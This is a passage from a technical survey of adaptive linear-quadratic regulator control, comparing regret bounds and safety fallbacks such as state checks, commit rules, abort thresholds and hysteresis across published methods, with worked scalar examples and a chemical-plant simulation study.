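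If the controller knows A instead, it can subtract A from A + BK to get BK, and the accuracy of its estimate of B depends on K. With K = −1.53 in the scalar system, the standard error of b after 10,000 steps is 0.0029, compared with 0.071 under weak probing when both parameters are unknown. The same log² T rate holds if the optimal gain has full row rank, so that natural variation in the state moves the input in every direction. The algorithm adds probing noise during a warm-up and stops adding it once the estimated gain clearly meets this condition.

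If the optimal gain is close to zero, knowing A hardly helps. Cassel and colleagues show this with a scalar system in which a = 1/√5, Q = R = 1 and b is either +h or −h, with h² = 1/(4√T). For a million steps, h is 0.016 and the optimal gain is less than 0.01 in size. To learn the sign of b, the controller has to apply inputs that are costly compared with what a correct gain would save. They prove that with noise of variance σ², expected regret is at least

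σ²√T/3,100 − 4σ²

for any algorithm, even one that knows a. This bound stays negative until T reaches about 154 million, so it establishes the rate but says little about shorter runs. Vignola and colleagues cite a more general lower bound of order √T for known A by Ziemann and Sandberg (2021), which also rests on changes to the model that the optimal feedback hides.

A rough model can also make probing unnecessary for a long time. In an analysis of controller identifiability, Liu shows that if the true parameters lie within a distance r of a nominal model, the nominal gain's regret over T steps is at most a constant times 1 + Tr². Leaving constants aside, this is below √T while T is below 1/r⁴. With r = 0.01, the controller could run for 100 million steps before learning became worthwhile.

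*Logarithmic Regret in Adaptive Control of Noisy Linear Quadratic Regulator Systems* (Akbari, Gharesifard and Linder, 2022) studies a controller that knows neither A nor B. After each period, the controller estimates B, and an outside source supplies a correction that points most of the way towards the true value. The controller then refits A and computes a new gain. It adds no more probing after a warm-up, and its expected regret is of order log² T.

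However, the outside source's hints about B must be much more accurate than anything that could be learned by watching the system. Estimates whose error shrinks like 1/t are enough, but the error of estimates from noisy data typically shrinks only like 1/√t. The result therefore shows how much information is missing more than it offers a practical way to get it.

Akbari and colleagues also explain why weaker probing cannot replace the hints. For probing to add only a logarithmic amount to the control cost, its variance must fall like 1/t. The total probing up to step t is then of order log t, so the error in B has a variance of order 1/log t. A gain error of that size adds a total of order T/log T to the control cost, far more than √T.

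### Self-tuning without probing

Almost the same small amount of information is enough in the regulator of Åström and Wittenmark. Liu (2026), in *Control and Identification in Least-Squares Self-Tuning Regulation with Unknown Input Gain*, studies systems with one input and one output. The goal is to make the output follow a bounded reference signal, with no penalty on the input. The controller fits all the coefficients by ordinary least squares and applies certainty equivalence without probing noise, safety checks or a fallback gain.

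Liu proves that, with probability one, the average squared input and output stay bounded and the average squared tracking error converges to the noise variance, the best possible value. The total excess over that value grows only like log n after n steps. The theorem assumes that inputs which cancel the predictable part of the output do not grow without limit. It also requires two conditions, on the order of the model and on common factors, and the estimate of the input coefficient b must never be zero. This last condition holds if the initial estimate is nonzero and the noise has a continuous distribution.

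The scalar system meets these assumptions. With a reference of zero and unit noise, Liu's formula gives a total excess cost of about 14 after a million steps. The closed-loop factor is then typically about 0.001 away from its target of zero, but the estimates of a and b are still typically 27 per cent off. They might be 1.33 and 0.127 instead of 1.05 and 0.1. Both are too large by the same factor, so their ratio, which determines the gain, is correct.

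The common factor is hard to learn because only the small tracking errors provide information about it. Their squares add up to log n, the same total as probing with variance 1/t. Liu shows that the squared error of the full set of coefficients shrinks like log log log n / log n, and that this rate is exact when the reference is zero. The squared error of the ratios shrinks at least as fast as log log n / n. The scalar controller would need about 10⁴³ steps to bring the typical error in b down to 10 per cent.

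To hold the output at a nonzero constant reference, however, the controller must estimate how strongly the input affects the output, and the steady input provides the information to do so. The squared error of all the coefficient estimates then shrinks at least as fast as log log n / n.

Slow learning of b is harmless only as long as the optimal gain depends on a/b alone. If an operator adds a penalty on the input (R = 1) after a million steps, the optimal gain depends on the common factor too, and these estimates would give the wrong gain. Liu's stability guarantee concerns long-run averages, so it doesn't limit how far the output can swing early on, when an estimate of b close to zero can produce a very large input.

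## How often does the fallback act, and what does it cost?

A false alarm replaces a good gain with a worse one for the whole dwell time. In the scalar system with almost no penalty on the input, if the learned gain is already the optimal −10.5, each state is just the latest noise and the average cost is 1. The controller switches to the fallback gain of −2 for a dwell time of ten steps when |x_t| reaches a threshold M.

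| Threshold M | Chance of an alarm at a step under the learned gain | Extra cost per alarm | Rise in average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0027 | 52 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.000063 | 66 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 0.00000057 | 86 | 0.005% |

The extra cost per alarm includes the cost of any repeat alarms that follow directly. It rises with M because the fallback starts from a larger state, but alarms become rare so quickly as M grows that the total extra cost still falls sharply.

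### The bound for a fixed learned gain

For any stabilising learned gain K_1, Lu and Mo proved in 2022 that the safeguard raises the long-run average cost by at most a constant times

t^{1/4} exp(−cM²)

where t is the dwell time and c depends on the system. The dwell time must be long enough for a common Lyapunov function to exist, and M must exceed a minimum that also depends on the system.

The exponential comes from the Gaussian tail of the noise. The switching depends on past noise, so the state is not Gaussian. Lu and Mo therefore bound it by a sum of past disturbances with geometrically shrinking weights. They divide the level M into geometrically shrinking shares, one for each term in the sum. If the sum exceeds M, at least one term exceeds its share, and a union bound over the terms gives a Gaussian-like tail without assuming independence.

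The factor t appears because the fallback acts at a given step only if an alarm occurred in one of the last t steps. The chance of this is at most t times the chance of an alarm at a single step.

The fourth root comes from converting this probability into a cost. With the same noise, the state under the safeguard equals the state that K_1 alone would have produced plus a deviation, which is the lingering effect of the steps when the fallback acted. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean square of the state, counted only on fallback steps, is at most the square root of the product of the state's mean fourth power and the fallback probability. Taking another square root shows that the typical size of the deviation is at most proportional to the fourth root of the probability. Because the cost is quadratic, the added cost includes a product of the K_1 state and the deviation, which is the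 largest term when the deviation is small.

This step is convenient, but it loosens the bound because the fourth root divides the exponent by four. In the scalar example, Lu and Mo's formula gives c ≈ 0.005, while the actual loss falls roughly like exp(−M²/2). The theorem also applies only when M is at least 5.9, where the actual loss is already below one part in a million. The bound explains why the loss vanishes, but it would be a poor guide for choosing M.

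### Thresholds that grow with log k

If the threshold and the dwell time both grow like log k, where k is the time step, the exponential factor becomes

exp(−c log² k) = k^{−c log k}

The exponent c log k eventually exceeds any fixed number, so the loss falls faster than any power of k. The extra factor (log k)^{1/4} from the dwell time doesn't change this. The designer doesn't need to know c.

The sum of the losses over all steps is therefore finite, and false alarms add only a bounded amount to regret once the learned gain has settled. How soon this happens again depends on the constant c. With c = 0.005, the exponential factor drops below 1/k only after about 10⁸⁷ steps, whereas with the true exponent of about 1/2 it does so from step 8.

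In their second paper of 2022, Lu and Mo allow heavy-tailed noise, assuming only that its fourth moment is finite. Under this assumption, the chance of an alarm falls like 1/M⁴ and the bound on the extra cost falls like t^{1/4}/M. With logarithmic schedules, the bound shrinks only like (log k)^{−3/4}, and its sum grows almost in proportion to T. To keep that sum near √T, the threshold would have to grow about as fast as √k, which would let a bad gain do much more harm before the fallback acts.

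### The cost study on a chemical plant

Lu and Mo tested these results on a simplified version of the Tennessee Eastman process, a model of a chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993 as a test problem for control engineers. The simplified model has eight states and four inputs, and the controller measures every state. The plant is stable without control, so the fallback is zero input. Q, R and the noise covariance are identity matrices.

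In Lu and Mo's first study, the controller learned by least squares and refit at steps that were powers of two. At step k, the threshold on the state was log(k+1) and the dwell time was log(k+1) steps, rounded down. At each step, they froze the learned gain, the threshold and the dwell time, and estimated the average cost with and without the safeguard. They knew no formula for the cost with switching, so they averaged it over 1,000 simulated trajectories of 100 steps each.

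Early on, some learned gains were destabilising, so their cost was infinite without the safeguard but finite with it. As the gains improved, the safeguard began to increase the net cost slightly. This increase then shrank faster than a straight line on a log-log plot, as the theory predicts. However, the study simulated only 100,000 steps for each k, too few to measure losses from alarms much rarer than one in 100,000 steps.

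In the second paper, Lu and Mo used the same plant with fixed gains and a threshold on the learned input. They first added 0.33 to every entry of the optimal gain, which gave the closed loop an eigenvalue of about 1.01 in absolute value. Without switching, the state grew exponentially, doubling about every 70 steps. A threshold of 1 and a dwell time of ten steps stopped this growth. They then used the optimal gain and raised the threshold from 0.4 to 3.1, with 100,000 trajectories of 1,000 steps for each value. The relative loss again fell faster than any power of the threshold.

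### From a frozen gain to a learning controller

These costs describe a controller that stops learning at step k and keeps its current policy forever. *Safe Linear-Quadratic Dual Control with Almost Sure Performance Guarantee* (Lu and Mo, 2021) uses the same idea to define safety. A learning process is "bounded-cost safe" if, at every step and for every possible sequence of noise, the control policy then in use would have a finite average cost if kept forever. The policy includes the safety check, so it can contain a destabilising gain and still meet the definition. Lu and Mo remark that bounded-cost safety does not guarantee stable trajectories.

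The 2021 controller meets the definition, and its frozen cost almost surely approaches the optimum at a rate arbitrarily close to 1/√k. But the frozen cost doesn't include the cost incurred while the controller learns, which depends on how long the alarms last.

### Three stages, proved in order

The 2023 analysis, which appeared in journal form as *Almost Surely √T Regret for Adaptive LQR* (Lu and Mo, 2025), divides a run at two random times. Lu and Mo define T_stab as the time from which every learned gain shrinks the Lyapunov function of the optimal loop, and every stay in the fallback is long enough to shrink it too. After T_nocb, the fallback never acts again. ("Nocb" stands for "no circuit-breaking", their name for the safeguard.)

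A proof about a learning controller can easily become circular, because good estimates require bounded states, bounded states require good gains, and good gains require good estimates. Lu and Mo avoid this by ordering the facts so that the proof of each relies only on earlier ones.

1. **The state is bounded.** As shown earlier, the input check and the stable fallback loop keep the state of order log k for any sequence of learned gains, including destabilising ones.
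2. **The estimates converge.** The bounded state, the probing noise and the gain check together bound the data matrix as described earlier. With probability at least 1 − 6δ, the squared error in A and B is then at most a constant times k^{−1/2} (log(k/δ))³ at every step after a starting time proportional to log(1/δ). This step does not require the alarms to have stopped.
3. **The learned gain becomes good enough.** Once the error is small, the learned gain is close to the optimal one and shrinks the Lyapunov function. The dwell time passes its required length at a fixed time that does not depend on the noise. The later of the two times is T_stab.
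4. **The alarms end.** After T_stab, the effect of the early period decays and the learned input settles to order √(log(k/δ)), which eventually stays below log k.

The system can still switch many times between T_stab and T_nocb, but the common Lyapunov function prevents this from causing growth. Without a long enough dwell time, the fourth step could fail even with perfect estimates, as in the endless cycle described earlier.

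### How long the alarms can last

Lu and Mo give tail bounds for both times. The chance that T_stab exceeds T is of order exp(−c√T). Their error bound strictly supports only exp(−c√T/log² T), because the smallest eigenvalue of the data matrix has two extra logarithmic factors, but the rest of the proof doesn't depend on the difference.

The probability that T_nocb exceeds T is at most of order T^{−α} for every α, however large. This is because the learned input after T_stab is bounded by C√(log k + log(1/δ)), ignoring a decaying term, and an alarm is impossible once log k exceeds this bound. With C = 1, that happens at step 15 for δ = 1/100 and at about step 124 for δ = 1/100,000,000, so making the failure probability δ a million times smaller makes the alarms end only about eight times later. For larger C the times are much longer, but they still grow more slowly than any power of 1/δ.

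The gain check can also prolong the alarms. In the scalar example, it rejects the optimal gain for almost 5,000 steps, no matter how well the controller learns the dynamics.

Other researchers had already observed that such alarms eventually stop. The bound on the time of the last alarm was new, and the almost-sure regret bound depends on it.

### From the last alarm to a regret bound

At each step, using a gain K_k instead of the optimal gain K adds

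x_k'(K_k − K)'(R + B'PB)(K_k − K)x_k

to the cost, apart from terms that average out. Lu and Mo sum this expression separately before and after T_nocb.

Before T_nocb, the gain may be bad or the fallback may be active, but the state and the learned input are both of order log k. Each step therefore adds at most order log²(k/δ), and the whole period adds roughly T_nocb times that. After T_nocb, the controller always uses the learned gain. The gain's squared error is of order k^{−1/2} log³(k/δ) and the squared state is of order log²(k/δ), so summing their product over the remaining steps gives a total of order √T log⁵(T/δ). Using the tighter bound on the state after the alarms stop would reduce the fifth power to a fourth.

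Chekan and colleagues use a similar division in their regret proof for systems with several modes. They add up the stretches under certified gains separately from those under the fallback, and bound the fallback total with the fallback's own Lyapunov equation.

Probing noise adds another √T log(T/δ), and random fluctuations in the cost add at most √T log²(T/δ). Altogether, for any fixed T that is large enough, the regret is at most a constant times

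(1/δ)^{1/4} + √T (log(T/δ))⁵

with probability at least 1 − δ. The first term covers the period before the last alarm.

Setting δ = 1/T² turns the first term into √T and log(T/δ) into 3 log T. So the regret at time T is at most a constant times √T (log T)⁵ with probability at least 1 − 1/T². The tail of T_nocb matters here because if the alarms could last for a time of order 1/δ with probability δ, the first term would become T² and the bound would be useless.

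The Borel–Cantelli lemma then implies that the bound holds almost surely. For large T, the chance that the regret ever exceeds the bound after step T is at most about 1/T, or one in a million when T is a million.

Part of the √T in this result comes from noise rather than learning. In the scalar system with Q = R = 1, even a controller that knows A and B has a total cost that typically differs from T J by about 73√T, because noise varies from run to run. For comparison, learning with well-chosen probing was estimated earlier to add 98√T on average. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the random part exceeds any fixed multiple of √T infinitely often, so no almost-sure bound for this controller can have exactly the order √T. Lu and Mo suspect that √T is the best almost-sure rate, as it is for expected regret, but this can hold only up to slowly growing factors.

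### What "almost surely" adds

Suppose a company runs 1,000 identical plants with a learning controller whose guarantee holds with probability 0.99. The guarantee permits ten failures on average, and a failed plant may never recover. Lu and Mo pointed out in 2021 that running the controller longer does not reduce the permitted failure probability, here δ = 0.01. The designer may also be unable to determine how much data is needed to achieve a given δ, since the amount can depend on the unknown A and B. Under an almost-sure guarantee, all 1,000 plants eventually stop raising alarms and approach the optimal average cost, although some take longer than others.

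Earlier almost-sure results were weaker or assumed more. According to Lu and Mo, Guo (1996) used a weighted form of least squares to obtain regret that almost surely grows more slowly than T, but gave no specific rate. *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* obtained √T regret almost surely by assuming that the loop stays stable throughout. That method relies for stability on a set of models estimated from finite data, and this set can be wrong with positive probability.

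An almost-sure rate for regret does not necessarily bound expected regret, because a few runs could have very high costs. The safety check prevents this by bounding the state, which keeps the total cost of even the exceptional runs close to order T. These runs have probability only 1/T², so they add almost nothing to expected regret.

However, the guarantee does not give a usable number for an individual plant, because the constant in front of √T (log T)⁵ and the time from which the bound holds both depend on the unknown A and B. An operator also cannot tell whether an alarm is the last one, because that depends on future noise. During the early steps, the controller may repeatedly apply destabilising gains, and even a state of order log k may damage equipment if the constant is large.

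The explicit constants in the proof are so large that the evidence for practical running times has to come from simulation. For a system the size of the simplified Tennessee Eastman model, the estimation bound requires δ below about 10⁻²² and applies only after 2.4 million steps. At step 300 million, it still allows a squared error of about 30 million in A and B.

### Ten thousand runs

Lu and Mo simulated their 2023 controller on the Tennessee Eastman model in 10,000 independent runs of 300 million steps each. As in the cost study, the fallback was zero input, and the controller refitted its gain whenever the step count reached a power of two. This version checked both the learned input and the gain against log k, and its dwell time was log k steps, rounded down.

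The average regret per step, relative to the optimal cost, fell like 1/√T, so ten times as many steps reduced it by a factor of about three. It approached zero even in the worst of the 10,000 runs.

No run raised an alarm after step 1.4 million. At one step per second, that would be 16 days into an operation lasting nine and a half years. Most runs raised their last alarm much earlier, and the distribution of last-alarm times had a rapidly falling tail. Since 1.4 million was the latest time among 10,000 runs, a new run would have about a one in 10,000 chance of raising an alarm after that.

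This test is easy in one respect because the plant is stable on its own. An alarm only switches off the learned input, so the engineer can design the fallback without prior knowledge of B. On an unstable plant, the fallback has to act correctly at every step while it is in use, and a poor one can account for most of the early cost, as the badly chosen K_0 did in Wang and Janson's simulations.

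## What other safeguards use a known stabilising gain?

The controllers described so far apply a learned gain straight away and withdraw it if the state, the input or the gain grows too large. Others run the fallback gain K_0 until the estimates of A and B are accurate enough, then switch to a learned gain. Some of these never check the state after the switch.

### Waiting until the estimates are accurate enough

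The controller of Simchowitz and Foster runs K_0 with probing noise of unit variance, in epochs that double in length. At the start of epoch k it fits A and B to the data of the previous epoch and computes

Conf = 6 (d log 5 + log(4k² det(3Λ)/δ)) / λ_min(Λ)

where Λ is the data matrix of the previous epoch, d the number of states and inputs together, and δ the failure probability that the designer accepts. With high probability, the squared error in the estimates is at most Conf. The controller commits to learned gains as soon as λ_min(Λ) is at least 1 and

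1/Conf ≥ 9 (54‖P̂‖⁵)²

where P̂ solves the Riccati equation for the estimated system. It never uses K_0 again.

The number 54‖P‖⁵ comes from a theorem about certainty equivalence. If the errors in A and B are both below 1/(54‖P‖⁵), the learned gain stabilises the true system, and its average cost exceeds the optimum by at most 142‖P‖⁸ times the squared error. Simchowitz and Foster prove this by following a straight line from the true system to the estimated one, a distance ε away. Along this line ‖P‖ changes at a rate of at most 4‖P‖³ε, so if 8‖P‖²ε is below 1 at the start, P stays finite, which guarantees that a stabilising gain exists.

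The rule is extremely cautious. For the scalar system with Q = R = 1, P is 17.1, so the controller commits only when its error bound falls below about 4 × 10⁻⁹. With δ = 0.01, reaching that bound takes more than 10²⁰ steps under the fallback. Yet in the same system, an estimate of b = 0.04, which was off by 0.06, gave a stabilising gain.

Cohen and colleagues fix the length of the warm-up in advance. Their controller runs K_0 with added noise for a number of steps proportional to √T, which reduces the squared error to order 1/√T. The constants are again large. For the scalar system, even with the unspecified constant in their formula set to one, the warm-up would last longer than the whole run unless T exceeded about 10¹⁷.

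### Strong stability

A controller that has committed still changes its gain whenever it refits, and switching between stabilising gains can make the state grow. Cohen and colleagues point out that a few changes may be enough to make it large. If each change can double the state before it settles, log₂ T changes can multiply it by T.

They rule this out with a quantitative form of stability. A gain K is (κ, γ)-strongly stable if ‖K‖ ≤ κ and A + BK = HLH⁻¹ for some H and L with ‖L‖ ≤ 1 − γ and ‖H‖ ‖H⁻¹‖ ≤ κ. Chekan and colleagues calculated their minimum stay from the same decomposition. Every stabilising gain satisfies the definition for some κ and γ. In the coordinates that H defines, the closed loop multiplies the norm of the state by at most 1 − γ at every step, and κ limits how much the state can grow in the original coordinates before it decays.

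For a sequence of gains, the coordinates must also change slowly. Cohen and colleagues require decompositions H_t L_t H_t⁻¹ whose norms obey common bounds, with κ the ratio of those bounds, and

‖H_{t+1}⁻¹ H_t‖ ≤ 1 + γ/2

The product of the closed-loop matrices then has the form H_t L_t (H_t⁻¹H_{t−1}) L_{t−1} … H_1⁻¹. Each L shrinks the state by at least 1 − γ and each bracket enlarges it by at most 1 + γ/2, which together give a factor below 1 − γ/2 per step. The factor κ enters once for the entire run instead of once per change. The state therefore satisfies

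‖x_t‖ ≤ κ e^{−γ(t−1)/2} ‖x_1‖ + (2κ/γ) max ‖w_s‖

The matrices keep their order in this argument, so they do not have to commute.

The extra condition excludes the earlier example with L_1 = [0.5, 2; 0, 0.5] and L_0 = [0.5, 0; 2, 0.5]. With H = diag(1, 1/3) for L_1 and H = diag(1/3, 1) for L_0, both gains are strongly stable with γ = 0.066. But each switch changes the coordinates by a factor of 3, and the condition allows at most 1.033. No other choice of H would satisfy the condition, because the state grows when the controller alternates between the two gains.

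To get gains that meet the condition, Cohen and colleagues solve a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem over matrices. The unknown is Σ, the joint covariance of state and input in the long run. The program minimises tr(QΣ_xx) + tr(RΣ_uu) subject to

Σ_xx ⪰ [Â B̂] Σ [Â B̂]' + W − μ tr(ΣV⁻¹) I

and the learned gain is Σ_ux Σ_xx⁻¹. Without the last term, the constraint says that the covariance must at least reproduce itself after one step. The last term loosens it, most of all in directions where the data matrix V holds little information. While the estimates are accurate enough, the covariance under the true optimal gain always satisfies the loosened constraint, so the program never overestimates the optimal cost.

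The controller solves the program again only when the determinant of V has doubled. Each solution comes with a matrix P_t that defines the coordinates H_t. Cohen and colleagues prove that every P_t is at most the true P and at least P minus a small multiple of the identity, so the coordinates change little from one solution to the next.

Simpler methods give the same protection. Simchowitz and Foster require enough accuracy that a single Lyapunov function, the optimal loop's, shrinks under every gain used after the commitment. Cassel and colleagues keep each gain long enough for any growth after a change to die out.

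### A gain that works for every plausible system

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Adaptive Control of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Dean, Mania and colleagues (2018) look for a controller that stabilises every system within a distance ε of the estimates, rather than designing for a single estimated model. After each epoch, they refit the model, compute a new ε and solve for a new controller.

If the true matrices differ from the estimates by Δ_A and Δ_B, the true system behaves like the estimated one with an extra disturbance, Δ_A x_t + Δ_B u_t. This disturbance depends on the state and input, so it feeds back into itself. It dies out if one trip round the loop always makes it smaller. For a scalar system with a single gain K, the test used by Dean and colleagues becomes

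q = √2 ε √(1 + K²) / (1 − |â + b̂K|) < 1

Among the controllers that pass, the program picks the one with the smallest value of √J/(1 − q), where J is the average cost on the estimated system. It therefore trades a slightly higher J for a larger margin.

Suppose the estimates for the scalar system with Q = R = 1 are exactly right and ε is 0.01. The best single gain by this criterion is about −1.9, compared with −1.53 for certainty equivalence, and it performs 3.5 per cent worse on the quadratic objective. Robustness requires stronger action here because a slightly weaker gain would not keep the state bounded. If ε is 0.04, the gain −1.53 no longer meets the criterion, and above 0.067 no gain does, so the controller has to keep the fallback.

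The test treats the errors in a and b as unrelated, which makes it stricter than necessary. Data collected under K_0 = −2 give a much more accurate estimate of a − 2b than of either a or b. Yet K_0, which the designer knows is stabilising, passes only if ε is below 0.047.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the controller stabilises the system in every epoch and regret is of order T^{2/3}, up to logarithms. Dean and colleagues compared it with three other methods in 500 simulated runs of the data-centre system, with the state weight ten times the input weight. Total regret was similar for all four. The robust controller did better on the average cost that would result if learning stopped and the current gain were used forever. Every method received the actual estimation error instead of a bound on it, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of a loose bound, although a separate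 check suggested that the effect on regret was small. The program can also include constraints on the state.

### One bad estimate under a commit rule and a state check

The scalar system with near-zero input cost is small enough to compare a commit rule with a state check directly. Simchowitz and Foster's constants would delay the decision too long, so this comparison uses a simpler commit rule. The controller starts with K_0 = −2 and unit probing noise. At steps 64, 128, 256 and so on, it commits to the learned gain if that gain would stabilise the system for every b in the 99 per cent confidence interval.

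Under K_0, the controller soon learns that a − 2b is about 0.85. If it treats this value as known, an estimate b̂ of b gives the learned gain −2 − 0.85/b̂, and the true closed-loop factor is 0.85(1 − b/b̂). This gain stabilises the system if b/b̂ lies between −0.18 and 2.18. The commit rule is therefore satisfied when the half-width of the interval for b is below 1.18|b̂|.

At step 64 the half-width is 0.32. If the estimate is 0.04, as in the earlier run, the commit rule requires a half-width below 0.047, so the controller keeps K_0 and never applies the bad gain of −23.25. A controller with a state check and no warm-up requirement applies this gain at once and withdraws it at step 67. The commit rule does not need the state to grow before it rejects the gain.

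This caution raises the control cost even when the estimate is good. The commit rule usually waits until step 512 or 1,024, and the fallback's cost per step is 2.6 above the optimum, not counting the cost of probing.

Now suppose the estimate at step 64 is −0.3. The interval runs from −0.62 to 0.02, which misses the true value of 0.1 but is narrow enough for the rule to commit. About one run in 700 produces such a false commitment at step 64. The learned gain is +0.83, which makes the state grow by a factor of 1.133 each step, and the commit rule includes no further test. Ignoring noise, a state that starts at 1.5 passes log t at step 73, where a state check would switch to the fallback. Without that check, the state at step 128 is 3,000 times its size at step 64.

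The next refit may not repair the damage. After committing, Simchowitz and Foster's controller moves every later estimate to the nearest point of the region it trusted when it committed. This helps the proof if the region contains the true parameters. If the simple rule did the same here, its best possible estimate would be 0.02, which gives a gain of about −41 and a closed-loop factor of −3.

### Why a small failure probability can mean an infinite expected cost

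Suppose a commit rule fails in one run in a million, and a failed run keeps the factor 1.133 forever, so its squared state grows by 28 per cent a step. After 56 steps, the failed runs add more than 1 to the expected cost of a step, as much as the optimal controller's entire cost per step. After 1,000 steps, they add more than 10¹⁰². The long-run average of the expected cost is therefore infinite, even though failures are this rare.

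A smaller δ only delays this. Even with δ = 1/T², the failed runs contribute roughly 1.28^T/T², which still grows exponentially. The expected regret can therefore be enormous even when a guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ.

*Minimal Expected Regret in Linear Quadratic Control* (Jedra and Proutiere, 2021) describes a repair that sets δ = 1/T² and also applies the fallback whenever the norm of the state exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of order log T, the loss in a failed run is at most order log² T per step, or T log² T in total. Failure has probability 1/T², so its contribution to the expected loss goes to zero as T grows. Without the state check, the loss in a failed run could be exponential in T, and a small δ would not be enough. The repair multiplies the regret bound by a logarithmic factor and requires the designer to fix T beforehand.

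Neither kind of guarantee implies the other. Cassel and colleagues leave open whether their log² T bound on expected regret also holds with high probability. It cannot for regret as defined here, because regret varies randomly between runs by order √T, as noted earlier. This variation averages out in the expectation but not in a single run.

### Returning to the fallback for good

The controller of Cassel and colleagues watches the state for exactly this reason. After a warm-up with K_0 it applies certainty-equivalent gains, and if

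‖x_t‖² > x_b or ‖K̂‖ > κ

it aborts and plays K_0 for the rest of the run. The threshold is

x_b = 135 n κ² σ² max(κ_0⁶, 4κ⁶) log(3T)

where n is the number of states, σ² the noise variance, and κ and κ_0 come from upper bounds on the costs of the optimal and the fallback gain. It is constant during the run, and the limit on the norm itself is of order √(log T).

Switching permanently to the fallback adds little to the expected cost because a false alarm is so unlikely. With probability at least 1 − 1/T², the estimates are accurate, every gain is strongly stable and the state never reaches the threshold. In the remaining runs, the cost per step is at most a constant times x_b before the abort, and the fallback keeps it finite afterwards. The state at the abort has no fixed bound, since the last disturbance could have any size, but large disturbances are rare enough that failures still add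 at most order log T to the expected cost.

The threshold has to be high for this to work. In the scalar system with Q = R = 1, a run of a million steps and exact knowledge of both costs, the formula allows a state of about 26,000, while the largest state under the optimal gain would be about 12. If the controller knows b but estimates a as 0.8, its gain of −0.21 gives the true system a growth factor of 1.029 per step, and the state would grow for roughly 300 steps before the abort. A threshold of log t would react much sooner, but if the controller then returned permanently to the known stabilising gain, learning would usually end within the first 20 steps, when false alarms are common.

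### Two limits instead of one

Jedra and Proutiere let the controller return to learning, but make it wait. They track S_t, the sum of ‖x_s‖² over all steps so far, and use two limits:

- If S_t exceeds nσ² t^{1+p}, the controller switches to the fallback.
- If S_t is below nσ² t^{1+p/2}, it may use the learned gain.
- Between the limits, it stays with whichever it was using.

A switch with separate limits for on and off has hysteresis, like a thermostat that starts heating at 19 degrees and stops at 21. At each step, the squared norm of the learned gain must also be at most t^p, where the designer can choose any positive p, and the smallest eigenvalue of the data matrix must be at least t^{1/4}. If either test fails, the fallback acts.

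S_t never decreases, so after an alarm the controller has to wait until the lower limit reaches it. With p = 1, an alarm at step τ keeps the fallback on at least until step τ^{4/3}. This wait acts as a very long dwell time and prevents the rapid switching that Lu and Mo criticised in Wang and Janson's rule.

It also makes the check slow to switch the fallback on and slow to switch it off. Suppose that, in the example with near-zero input cost and p = 1, the gain of −23.25 enters at step 1,024, when the state is 1.5 and S_t is 2,000. Without noise, S_t passes the upper limit about 25 steps later, with the state near 650, and the fallback then stays on until about step 17,000. A log t check would have acted after seven steps, with the state near 8. A smaller p tightens the upper limit, but with p = 0.1 the ordinary noise under K_0 would keep S_t above the lower limit for more than 10¹¹ steps,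 and the controller would not start using what it had learned until then.

Jedra and Proutiere prove that expected regret is at most of order √T log T and that the expected number of steps under the fallback is finite. Their algorithm does not use a failure probability δ, so the analysis can Consider every δ at once. For each δ, with probability roughly 1 − δ, all the conditions for good behaviour hold after a time that grows only like a power of log(1/δ). Before that time, the limits on S_t and on the gain keep the cost polynomial. A one-in-a-million run is therefore worse than a typical one by some power of 14, since log(10⁶) ≈ 14, and averaging over all δ gives a finite expectation. Lu and Mo's almost-sure bound also relies on choosing δ after the controller is fixed.

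### What each approach does better

All these methods assume that the designer knows Q, R and K_0. They differ in what else they require.

| Method | Further knowledge required | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Simchowitz and Foster | δ, below 1/T | regret of order √T, with probability 1 − δ |
| Cohen and colleagues | T, δ, noise variance, bounds on A, B and the optimal cost, decay rate under K_0 | regret of order √T, with probability 1 − δ |
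| Dean and colleagues | δ, noise variance, norm of the optimal gain, decay rate under it | stabilising in every epoch and regret of order T^{2/3}, with probability 1 − δ |
| Cassel and colleagues | T, noise variance, either A or B, bounds on both and on the costs | expected regret of order log² T |
| Jedra and Proutiere | scale of the noise | expected regret of order √T |
| Lu and Mo | nothing more | regret of order √T, almost surely |

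The regret rates leave out logarithmic factors, except for log² T.

A commit rule is the best choice where a single blow-up would damage the plant, because it keeps most bad gains from ever reaching the plant. However, the plant spends a long period under K_0, and the operator needs some other protection against a false commitment. Robust synthesis suits a plant where learning may stop at any time, since each epoch leaves a controller that stabilises the plant with high probability. It is less suitable when the designer has no good bound on the estimation error, because the program then finds either no controller or an overly cautious one.

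The abort rule is simple and controls the expected cost, but one false alarm ends learning, so its threshold must be far above normal operating levels. Hysteresis requires less prior knowledge and allows the controller to recover. Its limit on S_t still permits single states larger than √t, so it protects the average cost better than the equipment. The log t checks of Wang and Janson and of Lu and Mo react much earlier and keep the state smaller, but they allow doubtful gains to be used from the start.

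A designer can combine a commit rule with a log t check. The commit rule reduces the number of bad gains applied to the plant, and the check limits the damage from those that are still applied. Jedra and Proutiere's repair of Simchowitz and Foster's algorithm uses both.

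## What if no stabilising gain is known, or the system changes?

To know a fallback gain, the designer must already know something about the plant. In the scalar system, K_0 is stabilising when a + bK_0 lies between −1 and 1. If a is 1 or more, K_0 must have the opposite sign to b, so no gain works for both b and −b. Knowing K_0 also bounds the size of b. When a is greater than 1, the largest size of b that a given gain can handle is (a + 1)/(a − 1) times the smallest. This ratio falls from 41 at a = 1.05 to 3 at a = 2 and 1.5 at a = 5, so the designer must know the size of b more precisely when the plant is more unstable.

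If the plant is stable on its own, zero input is enough. Otherwise, the gain usually comes from a nominal model. Liu notes that a gain obtained this way stabilises every system sufficiently similar to the model. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* starts from a set of models that contains the true one. If no such set is available, it suggests a warm-up phase to find a rough model and a stabilising gain. The state can become very large during such a phase.

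### Random gains

Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis (2018), in *Finite Time Adaptive Stabilization of LQ Systems*, use random gains to find a stabilising one. Their algorithm draws a few gains K with standard Gaussian entries, runs each for a fixed time and estimates A + BK for each by least squares. With n states and m inputs, A and B have n(n + m) unknown entries and each estimate provides n² numbers, so 1 + m/n gains, rounded up, are enough. Two gains are enough if the plant has no more inputs than states. The algorithm combines the estimates into a set of models, and with probability at least 1 − δ the optimal gain for any model in the set stabilises the true system. For Gaussian noise, the required time grows as the cube of log(1/δ), apart from logarithms of the time itself.

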